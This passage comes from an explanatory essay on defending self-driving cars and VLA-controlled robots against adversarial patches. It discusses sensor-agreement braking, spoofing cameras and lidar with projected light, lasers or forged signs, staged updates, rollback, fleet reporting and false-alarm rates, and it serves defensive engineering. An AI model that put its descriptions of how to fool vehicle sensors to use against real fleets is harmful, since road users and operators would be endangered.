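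Against a patch that creates a false obstacle, it is better to brake only when both sensors report the obstacle. If the patch succeeds 80% of the time and the lidar reports a false obstacle in the same place 0.1% of the time, braking on either report stops the car on about 80% of passes. Requiring agreement reduces this to 0.08%. Braking on any report to protect pedestrians therefore makes it easier for an attacker to stop every car on a road. The car could instead slow down at first and brake hard only if another source confirms the obstacle.

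An attacker can also interfere with the other sensors. *Phantom Menace*, which Wang, Xu and Li cite, studies attacks on VLAs that use light projection and laser interference. Fooling two kinds of sensor consistently is harder than printing a patch, but a real object can fool both. A forged stop sign on a post has the right colours for the camera and the right shape for the lidar, so only the map would show that it doesn't belong there.

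### Updates, reports and rollback

Operational measures can limit the damage from an attack that succeeds. The evidence for these measures comes from ordinary software faults, such as those in Waymo's cars. They work somewhat differently against an attacker.

In a staged update, the operator installs new software on a small part of the fleet first and watches for problems. This catches frequent faults much better than rare ones. If 150 of 3,000 cars run the update for a week, they accumulate 1,050 vehicle-days. A fault that causes one event per 1,000 vehicle-days has about a 65% chance of appearing during that week. A fault that causes one event per 20,000 vehicle-days has only about a 5% chance of appearing, although it would cause about one event a week in the whole fleet.

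An adversarial weakness may not appear during a trial of a new version, because nobody has put up a patch that exploits it. Engineers have to look for it by attacking the new version themselves. They should also try patches that worked on the previous version, since successive versions often share most of their weights.

Rolling back to the previous version helps if the update introduced the problem. Waymo's school-bus trouble began with a new release, so an early rollback might have prevented some of the violations. But rollback won't remove a weakness in a backbone that both versions use, and attackers have had longer to study the older version. The operator may do better to keep vehicles away from the affected place while it prepares a fix, as Waymo did when it restricted freeway driving.

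An operator can divert vehicles from an adversarial patch sooner if individual vehicles report it. If 30 vehicles pass the patch each hour and each has an independent 25% chance of reporting it, the first report comes from the fourth vehicle on average, after about eight minutes.

False alarms make it harder to detect attacks across a fleet. If 100 robots each check one frame per second, the 1.7% false-alarm rate measured on OpenVLA would produce about 6,100 false alarms an hour. An operator could wait to act until several robots raise an alarm at the same place, but robots with the same network may all raise the same false alarm there.

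Identical vehicles may also all miss the same patch. If the 25% means that they all detect the same quarter of patches, the other three quarters go unreported no matter how many vehicles pass. A few vehicles with a different backbone on the same routes could detect some of those patches, at a much lower cost than maintaining several models for the whole fleet.
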